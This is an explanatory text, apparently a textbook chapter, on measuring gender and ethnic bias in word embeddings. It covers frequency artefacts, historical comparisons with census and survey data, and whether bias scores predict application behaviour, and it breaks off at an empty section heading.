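Bootstrap sampling shows how much scores vary when documents are resampled at random. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked which documents affect the scores most. They derived a formula that estimates how the WEAT effect size would change if a given article were removed, without retraining the vectors. They then checked the estimates by removing the articles with the largest estimated effects and retraining GloVe.

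One test compared how strongly science and arts words were associated with male and female words. The average effect size over ten runs was 1.14 for 1.4 million *New York Times* articles and 0.96 for a small Wikipedia corpus of 29,344 articles in simple English. Changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.15, so a difference of 0.1 between two embeddings means little unless the researcher has trained each of them several times.

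Removing 10 of the Wikipedia articles cut the effect size by 40%. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the sign of the effect. The researchers had chosen the articles for GloVe, but removing 10,000 also reduced word2vec's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

These figures make the test look more fragile than it normally is, because the researchers were looking for the articles whose removal would change the result most. They also removed 36 random sets of articles, and only 2 of those removals changed the result significantly, about as many as expected by chance.

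The effects of the influential articles were mostly easy to understand. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the association between science and men, and an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so searching for those words would have missed them.

Many of the articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their lists. Rare words have fewer contexts, so a few articles can move their vectors a long way. WEAT gives every word in a list the same weight, so this instability affects the result. Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far words moved. Dropping *hers* from a list of female words is an easy way to make a result more stable.

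### Word frequency

Frequency can also shift scores in a consistent direction. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) scored the most frequent words in two embeddings trained on web pages, using eight female words and eight male ones. The table shows the share of words that scored closer to the male words.

| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
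| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Caliskan and colleagues interpret this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. A simpler explanation is that the bias measure depends on word frequency. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by putting the 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia in random order, which kept every word's frequency but destroyed all the associations between words. They made five shuffled copies, trained skip-gram and GloVe on each, and averaged the results.

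Even with shuffled text, frequent words scored as male. The effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, and in GloVe rare words scored as female. Views about gender can't explain this, because the shuffled text contained no sentences. The researchers think this happens because the vectors partly encode how common a word is. *He* occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and *she* 3.5 million times, so very common words are closer to *he*.

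Writers may associate common words with men, so the shuffled text doesn't prove that the whole pattern in the web vectors is an artefact. But the male share of frequent words can't count as evidence of a masculine default until someone subtracts the part that shuffled text would produce.

How much word frequency distorts a ranking of occupations depends on the embedding. In the Google News vectors, Valentini and colleagues found a large shift toward male scores only among the 100 most frequent words, and few occupations are that common. In the GloVe vectors they tested, average scores across the whole frequency range moved from male to female as words became rarer, so one occupation could look more male than another just because its name is more common.

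The frequency of the base words also matters. In the 2022 study, Valentini and colleagues deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing *he* to reduce the word's occurrences from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000. The remaining sentences still used *he* in the same ways, so the scores should not have changed much, but in GloVe they changed completely. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. In fastText, every word scored as female. Skip-gram scores changed the least, and mainly for frequent words.

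Cutting *he* to 10,000 occurrences is extreme, as it makes *she* more than 300 times as common, whereas in ordinary text *he* is about three times as common as *she*. But the same thing happened with *african* and *european*, and with *rich* and *poor*, and racial comparisons often use names with very different frequencies. The researchers also tried 78 combinations of training settings on shuffled text, and cosines depended on frequency in all of them.

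### Corrections and direct counts

A researcher who has the training text can train a second embedding on a shuffled copy and subtract each word's score in that embedding from its original score. A researcher who has only a downloaded embedding can compare each word with others of similar frequency, which removes part of the effect of frequency. Ono, Ross and Saiki tested whitening in 2026, which corrects a related problem where a direction shared by the word vectors gives unrelated words a positive cosine.

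Another approach is to leave the vectors out. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), calculated from direct counts, showed no clear dependence on frequency in the shuffled text, although it had a slight male skew throughout. It also comes with a simple margin of error. Valentini and colleagues showed in their 2021 study that the 95% confidence interval for the log ratio is approximately

log ratio ± 1.96 × √(1/*f* + 1/*m*)

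where *f* and *m* are the numbers of times the word occurs near the female and male words. In the invented counts used earlier, *nurse* occurred 100 times near *she* and 125 times near *he*, and was four times as frequent near *she* after correcting for how common the pronouns are. The interval runs from 3.1 to 5.2 times. With only 4 and 5 occurrences, the estimate would still be four times, but the interval would run from 1.1 to 15.

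The same study compared this test with a permutation test that shuffled the eight female and eight male words used to compute skip-gram scores for occupations. Only two occupations had scores significantly different from zero in the permutation test, while most were significant in the test on counts. The researchers conclude that permutation tests need longer word lists to detect real associations.

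They also corrected both tests for the number of occupations. The correction matters even more for a full ranking, because testing 26,377 words at the 5% level would produce about 1,300 false positives in a text with no associations.

The confidence interval formula assumes that occurrences are independent, which is seldom true. A single long article about one nurse might contain 30 of the 100 occurrences near *she*, which would make the interval too narrow. Drawing bootstrap samples of whole articles and recounting gives a more accurate interval, and is much faster than training 20 embeddings.

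## Comparing rankings with employment figures and surveys, decade by decade

When a ranking passes the tests against chance and retraining, the researcher still has to find out what it reflects. *Nurse* may score towards *she* because most nurses are women and reporters write about actual nurses. It may also score closer to *she* than expected from the share of women in nursing, because writers think of nursing as women's work. Employment figures and surveys come from outside the text, so they can help separate the two explanations.

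A basic comparison has five steps:

1. List occupations that have a one-word name and reliable employment figures, before looking at any scores.
2. Compute each occupation's difference score.
3. Look up the share of its workers who are women, for the years the text covers.
4. Plot the scores against the shares and compute the correlation.
5. Examine the occupations furthest from the line of best fit.

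Many researchers report r², the square of the correlation. It is the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted from the other using a straight line. A correlation of 0.7 gives an r² of 0.49, or about half of the variation.

### Relative norm distance

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Garg and colleagues, who used distances between vectors instead of cosines. They averaged the vectors of 20 female words, such as *she*, *daughter* and *aunts*, and those of 20 male words. With *f* for the female average and *m* for the male one, a word *w* scores

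|*w* − *m*| − |*w* − *f*|

which is positive when *w* is closer to the female average. They call the sum of these scores over a list of words the relative norm distance.

This is close to a difference score. If all the vectors have length 1, |*w* − *f*|² = 2 − 2cos(*w*, *f*), and some school algebra gives

|*w* − *m*| − |*w* − *f*| = 2[cos(*w*, *f*) − cos(*w*, *m*)] / (|*w* − *m*| + |*w* − *f*|)

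A word nearly at right angles to both averages is a distance of about √2 from each, so its score is about 0.7 times the difference between the two cosines. In the invented example, *nurse* has cosines of 0.56 and 0.36, so its distances are 0.94 and 1.13, and its score is about 0.19.

The average of several different unit vectors has a length below 1, and the published formula includes no step to rescale it. If the two averages have different lengths, every word's score shifts towards the group with the shorter one. This hardly affects the order of a ranking, but it moves the zero point. In the November 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues compared distances with cosines in eight settings and found correlations between 0.973 and 0.999, so the choice of formula matters little for their results. The preprint's female word list also has *femen* in place of *females*, probably a typing error.

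### Women's share of each occupation

The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (April 2018) has different figures from the preprint, and the table gives both. All rows except the last give r² values for the Google News vectors.

| Comparison | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Score and women's share of the occupation | 0.462 | 0.499 |
| The same, professional occupations only | 0.548 | 0.595 |
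| Score and crowd workers' stereotype ratings | 0.66 | 0.655 |
| Score and women's share, for the occupations with ratings | 0.41 | 0.452 |
| Correlation between the two sets of residuals (explained below) | 0.65 | 0.811 |

The preprint expressed women's share as the logarithm of the ratio of women to men, while the published version subtracted the percentage of men from the percentage of women. An r² of 0.499 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, which Valentini and colleagues also found with vectors trained on Wikipedia. Occupations with about as many women as men scored close to zero.

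Other vectors gave much weaker results. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues report an r² of 0.127 for GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl and 0.085 for those trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

Other researchers found strong correlations using the same kinds of vectors. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl and found a correlation of 0.90 (r² = 0.81) with women's share of 50 occupations in 2015. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* reports a strong correlation with British employment figures, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

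The formula may account for part of this disagreement. Caliskan and colleagues subtracted the average cosine with male words from the average cosine with female words, then divided by the standard deviation of that occupation's cosines with all the gendered words. The result measures how consistently the female words are closer, not how much closer they are. If an occupation has a cosine of 0.11 with every female word and 0.10 with every male word, the gap is only 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.005, so the score is 2, the maximum. The studies also used different occupations and different gendered words. A correlation from one set of choices is therefore weak evidence of how closely vectors follow employment.

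The occupations furthest from the line are often informative. In the preprint, *secretary* tops the list of occupations that score more male than their workforce would suggest, and *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* also puts it among the most male occupations. Most office secretaries are women, but news articles often use the word for cabinet members, such as the secretary of state, so the vector and the employment figures refer to different jobs.

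### Stereotypes beyond the employment figures

The crowd workers' ratings came from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a correlation of 0.51 between ratings and scores across their full list of occupations. The preprint lists 44 occupations that had both a rating and census figures. For these, the scores agreed better with the ratings, which reflect people's beliefs about a job, than with the census figures on who did it.

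Beliefs about occupations overlap with employment, however, since people know that most nurses are women. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues therefore used a joint regression to predict the vector score from both crowd ratings and women's share of employment. The ratings remained significant (p < 10⁻⁵), but women's share did not (p > 0.2).

The published version leaves out this regression and reports a related test:

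1. Fit a line that predicts an occupation's vector score from women's share of its workers. The residual is how far the actual score lies from the line.
2. Do the same for the crowd rating.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

If the vectors reflected employment plus random error, the two sets of residuals would be unrelated. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.811.

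The residual correlation of 0.811 is hard to reconcile with the published r² values of 0.655 and 0.452. All three can be right only if the crowd ratings and women's share correlate at about 0.38 or about 0.96, but the preprint's figures imply about 0.8. With that value, the published r² values would give a residual correlation of about 0.6. Both 0.6 and 0.811 are far from zero, so the finding does not depend on which is right, but 0.6 is the safer estimate.

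Mismatched census categories could also produce part of this correlation. The researchers matched categories to words by hand, so *engineer* covers chemical and electrical engineers, and the figures for chemists count towards both *chemist* and *scientist*. Where a category fits a word badly, the crowd rating and the vector score will both seem to differ from the employment figures in the same direction, because both are based on the word rather than the census category. The comparison is good evidence that vectors contain more than employment statistics, but it cannot show how much of the rest is stereotype.

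### Occupations nearest each group's surnames

Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings matched survey answers better for gender than for race, partly because of the words in their survey. Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames to represent each ethnic group. They started with surnames that were common in a group or held mostly by its members, then kept those that appeared most often in their historical text. This method gave almost identical lists for white and Black Americans, so they left Black Americans out.

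With three groups, they compared the distance to one group with the average distance to the other two:

score for group 1 = ½(|*w* − *v*₂| + |*w* − *v*₃|) − |*w* − *v*₁|

These occupations scored highest in the Google News vectors:

| Rank | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | housekeeper | professor | smith |
| 2 | mason | official | blacksmith |
| 3 | artist | secretary | surveyor |
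| 4 | janitor | conductor | sheriff |
| 5 | dancer | physicist | weaver |
| 6 | mechanic | scientist | administrator |
| 7 | photographer | chemist | mason |
| 8 | baker | tailor | statistician |
| 9 | cashier | accountant | clergy |
| 10 | driver | engineer | photographer |

*Smith* is first in the white column because it is a common surname. The researchers left it out of their regressions, along with *conductor*, which can mean someone who works on a train or leads an orchestra.

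*Mason* can appear in two columns because the formula compares a word's distance from each group with its average distance from the other two. If a word is 1.2 from the Hispanic and white averages and 1.4 from the Asian one, it scores 0.1 for Hispanic, 0.1 for white and −0.2 for Asian. Both positive scores come from the word's greater distance from Asian surnames, and they don't distinguish the Hispanic and white groups. *Photographer* is in the same two columns. *Mason* is also a surname, which may have helped put it in the white column.

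Garg and colleagues see the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans in the high rankings of *professor*, *physicist* and *scientist*. But *official* and *secretary* rank just as high, and they may come from news about politics in Asia. The embedding associations agreed moderately with the 2010 census for Hispanic workers (r² = 0.279) and very weakly for Asian workers (r² = 0.065, p = 0.041). The Asian list is therefore poor evidence of which jobs Asian Americans do, and the researchers linked it to a stereotype only by interpreting ten words.

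### Comparing places

Researchers can also compare embeddings from different places. For *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues used English-language tweets to train a separate embedding for each of 99 countries, each American state and Washington, D.C. The tweets and many of the gender-gap statistics date from 2018, so the paper provides little evidence about recent years.

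In countries where words about government were closer to female words, women tended to have more political power (r² = 0.28). In the American embeddings, words about threat, such as *dangerous* and *toxic*, were closer to female words in states where women earned less relative to men (r² = 0.51). Four random sets of words served as a control, and none reached an r² above 0.09 for any of the international statistics.

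The control is useful, but the headline figures are probably too high. Friedman and colleagues tested many combinations of word sets and statistics. For the international results, they also had a program use a fifth of the countries to choose the best-fitting words from each set, then included those countries in the final calculation. The results also varied by algorithm. With words chosen using all the states, threat words and the pay gap had an r² of 0.61 with word2vec but only 0.30 with GloVe. Word frequency is another possible explanation, as it was for the regional results on race from van Loon and colleagues.

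### One embedding for each period

Historical comparisons follow the same logic, with periods in place of countries:

1. Divide the text into periods, such as decades.
2. Train a separate embedding on each period with the same settings, and repeat the training several times.
3. Keep only words that are frequent enough in every period.
4. Compute difference scores within each embedding.
5. Compare them with employment figures or surveys from the same period.

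Shorter periods show the timing of a change more precisely but leave less text for each embedding. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years*, which uses articles from Kenya's *Daily Nation*, pools the text into three-year periods and checks the results against single-year embeddings.

Researchers cannot measure how much *nurse* changed by subtracting its 1910 vector from its 1950 vector, because each training run ends in an arbitrary orientation. Training starts from random numbers and depends only on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together.

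Suppose *she* is (0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* is (0.8, 0.6) in the 1910 embedding, and a quarter turn puts them at (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) in the 1950 embedding. The cosine between *she* and *nurse* is 0.96 in both, so the relation between the words has not changed. But the cosine between the two vectors for *nurse* is 0, which would wrongly suggest that its meaning had changed completely.

Alignment removes this rotation. The researcher takes the words that both embeddings contain and puts their vectors in two tables, *A* and *B*, with one row per word in the same order. The researcher then finds the rotation *Q* that brings *AQ* as close as possible to *B* by computing the singular value decomposition *A*ᵀ*B* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and setting *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. The two vectors for *nurse* can then be compared directly. Alignment works well if most words kept their meanings, but any error in the rotation looks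 like a change in meaning.

Difference scores avoid the problem. Each one uses three vectors from the same embedding, and rotating all three leaves the cosine unchanged. This code computes the scores for each period and compares them with employment figures:

```python
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

# models: {1910: vectors, 1920: vectors, ...}, one gensim embedding per period
# share:  {1910: {"nurse": ..., "lawyer": ...}, ...}, women's share of workers

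def difference_scores(kv, targets, a="she", b="he"):
    d = kv.get_vector(a, norm=True) - kv.get_vector(b, norm=True)
    d = d / np.linalg.norm(d)
    return np.array([kv.get_vector(w, norm=True) @ d for w in targets])

first = min(models)
jobs = [w for w in share[first]
        if all(w in kv for kv in models.values())
        and all(w in s for s in share.values())]

for year, kv in models.items():
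    s = difference_scores(kv, jobs)
    women = [share[year][w] for w in jobs]
    print(year, "mean score", s.mean(),
          "correlation", spearmanr(s, women)[0])
```

Scores from different periods are comparable in that they measure the same thing, but a change can still come from the amount of text or from word frequencies. A simple safeguard is to score a few words that should have nothing to do with gender, such as *table* and *river*. If these moved towards *she* as much as *lawyer* did, the change is not specific to lawyers.

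### American occupations from the 1910s to the 1990s

For the twentieth century, Garg and colleagues used nine existing embeddings, one per decade, trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). The census figures came from a database that classifies every worker's occupation under the 1950 census system, which keeps the categories constant across decades.

The scores were significantly related to women's share of occupations in every decade, but less closely than in the Google News vectors. The table uses the regressions in the preprint's appendix. The last column converts the slope into how many times higher the ratio of women to men was, on average, in an occupation that scored 0.05 higher.

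| Decade | r² | Ratio of women to men, for a score 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.268 | 10.7 times |
| 1920s | 0.301 | 8.3 times |
| 1930s | 0.284 | 7.4 times |
| 1940s | 0.214 | 4.4 times |
| 1950s | 0.133 | 3.8 times |
| 1960s | 0.236 | 6.2 times |
| 1970s | 0.139 | 4.4 times |
| 1980s | 0.180 | 4.8 times |
| 1990s | 0.107 | 2.9 times |

Garg and colleagues argue that a given score corresponds to about the same percentage of women in every decade. In the published version, a single line fitted to all decades had an r² of 0.236, and adding a separate term for each decade raised it only to 0.298. The margins of error around the slopes are wide, but the estimated slope more than halved between the 1910s and the 1990s, so converting an old score into a percentage would give only a rough answer.

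In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women still scored towards men. The researchers call this an additional bias against women. They may be right, but word frequency alone can also shift scores towards men, as the experiments with shuffled Wikipedia showed.

The average score moved steadily towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of these occupations rose. This agreement is weaker evidence of a link than it looks on a chart, because any two quantities that rise over the same decades will seem to move together. A stricter test would be to check whether scores changed most for the occupations that women entered fastest.

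### Surveys from the past

Garg and colleagues tested whether changes in word embeddings matched changes in surveyed stereotypes of Chinese people. They used surveys that psychologists published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, which asked Princeton students which traits they associated with various ethnic groups. They compared the answers about Chinese people with how close the same traits were to Chinese surnames in the embedding for each decade. Across all the surveys, r² was 0.146. For changes between 1933 and 1969, it was 0.472 (p = 0.014).

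The second figure is more interesting because a general upward trend cannot explain why some traits moved more than others. But an r² of 0.472 with that p-value implies that only about 12 traits were compared, and Princeton students were a narrow sample of Americans.

For gender, the researchers used ratings of 230 adjectives from studies published in 1977 and 1990, in which people judged how strongly each word was associated with women or men. The r² values were highly significant but small, with a minimum of 0.095. A correlation of about 0.3 across 230 words is enough to detect a general tendency, but far too weak to show that any one adjective was a stereotype.

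### Adjectives closest to women

These were the adjectives most associated with women in three of the decade embeddings:

| Rank | 1910s | 1950s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charming | delicate | maternal |
| 2 | placid | sweet | morbid |
| 3 | delicate | charming | artificial |
| 4 | passionate | transparent | physical |
| 5 | sweet | placid | caring |
| 6 | dreamy | childish | emotional |
| 7 | indulgent | soft | protective |
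| 8 | playful | colorless | attractive |
| 9 | mellow | tasteless | soft |
| 10 | sentimental | agreeable | tidy |

The lists for the 1910s and 1950s read like descriptions of characters in novels. *Morbid*, *artificial* and *physical* may instead come from medical writing, in phrases such as *artificial insemination*. If so, part of the change between the columns reflects the kinds of books in the collection. The lists for men have similar oddities, such as *honorable*, which is in the top three in all nine decades, probably because it is a title for judges and politicians.

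*Hysterical* was among the top five words for women in the 1920s and had dropped out of the top hundred by the 1990s, while *emotional* rose. The change makes sense, since doctors diagnosed women with *hysteria* until the middle of the century. But in the Google News vectors, *hysterical* is more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is. For this reason, Garg and colleagues warn against relying on a single word's rank.

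The researchers also grouped adjectives by subject. Words for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, moved towards women by 0.005 per decade between the 1960s and the 1990s. At this rate, they calculated, the words would be equally associated with women and men shortly after 2020. That date is an extrapolation, which assumes that the trend over those four decades continued for another three. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend.

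### The shift of the 1960s and 1970s

To look for turning points, Garg and colleagues scored a long list of adjectives in every decade and computed the correlation between each pair of decades. Neighbouring decades were the most similar, as expected. The decades also fell into two blocks, split between the 1960s and the 1970s. The scores changed more between those two decades than between any other neighbouring pair (p < 10⁻⁴), and the change coincided with the height of the women's movement.

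A change in the collection of books could produce the same pattern, but it should have affected every group in the same decade. The best evidence against this explanation is that other groups had breaks at different times. For Asian surnames, the significant breaks were between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. Russian surnames had one in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, and Hispanic surnames changed gradually.

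The cause of a break is harder to establish than its date, because the twentieth century had so many important events that a researcher can find one near almost any break. Garg and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

The adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from words such as *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in the 1910s to *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive* in the 1990s. Words for outsiders became steadily less associated with Asian surnames, except around the Second World War.

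The researchers also trained embeddings on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year windows. Words for Islam were always closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. But the "terrorism" list also includes *war*, *military*, *soldier* and *resistance*, so ordinary reporting on a war in a mainly Muslim country would raise the measured association even if no article mentioned terrorism.

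### Two centuries of Google Books

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, extended the comparison back to 1800. They used existing embeddings for 20 decades, trained on about 850 billion words from English-language books, and studied 14 groups, including men, women, Black, Irish, old and poor people. For each group and decade, they found which of about 600 traits and 14,000 words were closest to the group. They then looked up how positive or negative each word was in existing ratings.

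At least half of a group's top words changed from one decade to the next, while the average positivity of those words mostly stayed the same. *Poor*, *Black*, *Hispanic* and *Irish* had the most negative traits overall. The researchers conclude that the content of stereotypes changes more easily than their tone.

The first result needs a baseline for how many top words change when no time has passed. With small collections of text, resampling alone can replace every word in a list of nearest neighbours, as it did for *pregnancy* in court opinions. Google Books is far larger, so its lists may be more stable, but training two embeddings on separate halves of the same decade's text would measure how much they vary.

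The second result is less sensitive to such noise because averaging cancels much of it. But it relies on modern ratings, which may be wrong for words whose tone has changed since 1800. Rare words also tend to be near negative words, which could make a group with rare labels look permanently disliked.

*Fat* had the most positive traits of all 14 groups. In the early decades, writers associated fatness with prosperity and good humour, and the group's traits included *generous*, *jolly* and *merry*. An average over 200 years hides this early association, so results for separate decades are easier to interpret.

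### Japan before and after the war

Most of this research concerns English, but in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding on Japanese books and magazines for each year from 1900 to 1999. They scored 85 words for the home, 551 for work and 35 for politics the way the Word Embedding Association Test scores its target words. They removed words that are gendered by definition, such as *housewife*.

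The researchers wanted to know whether trends changed around 1945. During the Allied occupation that followed, Japanese women gained the vote, and new laws guaranteed equality and banned unequal pay. The table shows the average change in score per year, multiplied by 10,000. Positive numbers mean that scores moved towards women.

| Words | 1900–1944 | 1946–1998 | p-value for the change in trend |
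|---|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.8 | +0.5 | 0.092 |
| Work | −1.7 | +1.6 | 0.00004 |
| Politics | −2.7 | +2.3 | 0.000004 |

Words for work and politics moved towards male words before the war and towards female words after it, but they remained closer to male words for most of the century. Words for the home stayed closest to female words throughout. This fits the history, since the reforms concerned employment and politics more than family life.

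The changes were small, with the score for politics rising by only about 0.012 over the 52 years after the war. The contrast with the home is also less certain than the p-values suggest, because a change can be real without being statistically significant. Testing the contrast directly would mean checking whether the trend for politics changed by more than the trend for the home.

Sakai and colleagues compared scores for 18 occupations with Japanese census figures and found a correlation of 0.364 (r² = 0.13) with women's share of each occupation. One of the 18 was *geisha*, which had the highest average score and is a women's occupation by definition. Recalculating the correlation without it would show how much the result depends on that one word.

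Another concern is that the amount of text fell sharply in 1945, and again from about 1970, because the archive includes only works whose copyright has expired. The quality of the yearly embeddings closely followed the amount of text, and the researchers excluded 1999 because its embedding was poor. The government also reformed the writing system in 1946, which changed the spelling of many words at the point where the researchers looked for a break.

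### Changes in the archive

The Japanese study's sources were unusually well documented. Their mix of book genres was stable over the century, so it is unlikely to explain the trends. Genre mix is a bigger concern with Google Books, where the balance of fiction and non-fiction is uneven. If medical books make up more of the collection in one decade than in another, *nurse* and *maternal* will have different neighbours even if writers in each genre keep using the words in the same way.

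COHA balances fiction and non-fiction over time, but it is much smaller than Google Books. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* reports about 410 million words for COHA and 850 billion for Google Books. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated their analysis on COHA and found similar results, which makes a change of genres a less likely explanation for them. A later project by Charlesworth, described in Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, adds the *New York Times* archive and a web crawl. With several sources, a researcher can check whether a trend appears in each one separately, which would not be possible if they were joined end to end, with books for the early years and web pages for the later ones.

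Words also change meaning. *Gay* once usually meant cheerful, so its neighbours in 1910 are weak evidence of attitudes to gay people. Choosing another label does not fully solve this, because two labels for the same group can have different histories. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* uses yearly embeddings of the *New York Times*, in which the nearest neighbours of *gay* in 2015 include *interracial* and *couples*, while those of *homosexual* include *premarital* and *bestiality*. Occupation words change too. In 1910, a *computer* was a person who did calculations. Reading each word's nearest neighbours in every period is a quick way to catch such changes.

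Older decades often have less text, which makes their vectors less reliable. Garg and colleagues found that the words in their lists became more frequent over the century as the collections grew, but that the variation among the vectors in each list stayed roughly constant, except for Russian names. This suggests that the growth in data did not cause their main trends.

Scanning also adds errors. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* lists damaged originals, complicated page layouts and difficult typefaces among the causes. These errors can affect one base word more than the other. Until about 1800, English printers used a long s (ſ) at the beginning and in the middle of words, and scanning software often reads it as an *f*. *She* then becomes *fhe* and *sister* becomes *fifter*, while *he* and *his* come out correctly. Female words therefore look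 rarer in the oldest books than they were, and a difference in frequency between the base words can distort the scores. Searching for *fhe* in each decade shows how serious the problem is, and replacing *fhe* with *she* before training removes much of the problem.

An archive contains only the writing of people who could publish and whose work someone kept. In the Japanese books, between 66% and 92% of the authors in any year were probably men. Google Books holds an estimated 4% to 6% of all books ever published. An embedding trained on such a collection can show how published authors wrote about women or immigrants, but it tells us much less about what most people of the time believed.

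Shuffling the archive is a good way to test whether a trend is more than an accident of sampling and training. The researcher pools the documents from all periods, divides them at random into groups the same sizes as the original periods, and trains a new embedding on each group. Every group contains the same mixture of dates, so differences between them cannot be historical. If *lawyer* moves by 0.03 between two shuffled groups, a movement of 0.03 between the 1950s and the 1990s needs no historical explanation. Shuffling also mixes genres and scanning quality, so it cannot detect changes in either. To check for those changes, the researcher has to repeat the analysis on one kind of text, such as novels alone or a single newspaper.

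## From associations in the vectors to the behaviour of a system

Employment figures and surveys help explain where an association comes from, but not how a search engine or hiring program that uses the vectors will behave. Researchers often present a skewed ranking as a warning that such a system will treat people unfairly, but that prediction must be tested separately.

### A search for a computer science student

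Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical search for *cmu computer science phd student*, where *cmu* stands for Carnegie Mellon University. The directory has 127 student pages that are nearly identical apart from the names. Word vectors can improve the search because they place *graduate research assistant* close to *phd student*. But they also place computing terms closer to male names than to female ones. If two pages differed only in the names *John* and *Mary*, the search engine would rank John's page higher.

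The argument has three links:

| Link | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text to vectors | Are computing terms closer to *John* than to *Mary*? | Many researchers have tested associations of this kind. |
| Vectors to task program | Does the search engine rank John's page higher? | Bolukbasi and colleagues did not run the search. Others have tested similar links for other tasks. |
| Task program to decision | Does an employer contact John and not Mary? | Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test this. |

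The second link depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the search engine scores a page by the average similarity between its words and the query, and that *John* is 0.05 more similar to the query than *Mary*. On a page of 300 words, replacing one *Mary* with *John* raises the score by 0.05/300, or less than 0.0002. That would decide the order of two otherwise identical pages, but it would hardly ever matter if the pages described different research.

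Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for such differences in their overall measure of bias, which averages |cos(*w*, *g*)|^*c* over the words *w* that should be neutral, where *g* is the gender direction. With *c* = 1, this is the average distance from zero, which was 0.08 for occupations. With *c* = 0, every word with a score other than zero counts as fully biased. This strict version suits an application where even a slight preference for one candidate is unacceptable.

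### Whether WEAT predicts unequal performance

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) carried out the best-known test of the second link in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or its version for sentences, and knew of no research confirming that a lower score makes an application fairer.

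The researchers studied coreference resolution (working out which person a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. In the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a program that relies on stereotypes may link *she* to the nurse. For each task, they compared the program's precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) between groups. A hate speech filter with low recall for tweets about women leaves more abuse of women online, and one with low precision removes more harmless tweets.

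Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. Train an embedding with word2vec or fastText, and measure its bias with WEAT.
2. Train the task program on these vectors, and measure the gap in performance between groups.
3. Weaken or strengthen the stereotyped associations in the embedding.
4. Measure both kinds of bias again, and repeat until there are enough results to compute a correlation.

Step 3 used two methods. The first removes up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and removing sentences about male housekeepers strengthens it. The second, Attract-Repel, moves the vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart after training.

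If WEAT were a reliable guide, every experiment would show a positive correlation:

| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive | None |
| English hate speech, gender | For recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with removed text | The same pattern, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
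| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Some negative for precision | Positive for recall, with removed text only |

Coreference gave the clearest link, probably because its test sentences and the WEAT lists share common career words. Moving *she* closer to those words directly helps the program with sentences about women in those jobs. The hate speech task has no such overlap with the WEAT lists.

The choice of algorithm could matter more than the WEAT score. Before any adjustment, the precision of the English filter built on fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men, although both embeddings were trained on tweets.

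Noise may explain some of the missing correlations. WEAT scores vary between retrainings of the same embedding, and the Spanish experiments had fewer results, mostly bunched together. But noise does not easily explain the negative correlations. The study is strong evidence against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the application. It did not test difference scores for single words, which might predict errors on those words better.

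Later evidence is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites studies that found weak correlations after fine-tuning (training a language model further for one task) and others that found stronger correlations when the user only gives the model written instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier researchers may have missed a link because they measured the two kinds of bias differently. Using the same measure for both, it finds that bias in a pre-trained model can carry over to its tasks. The criticism is fair, but similar measures are also more likely to agree, and a WEAT score has little in common with an error rate.

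### Associations that matter without a decision

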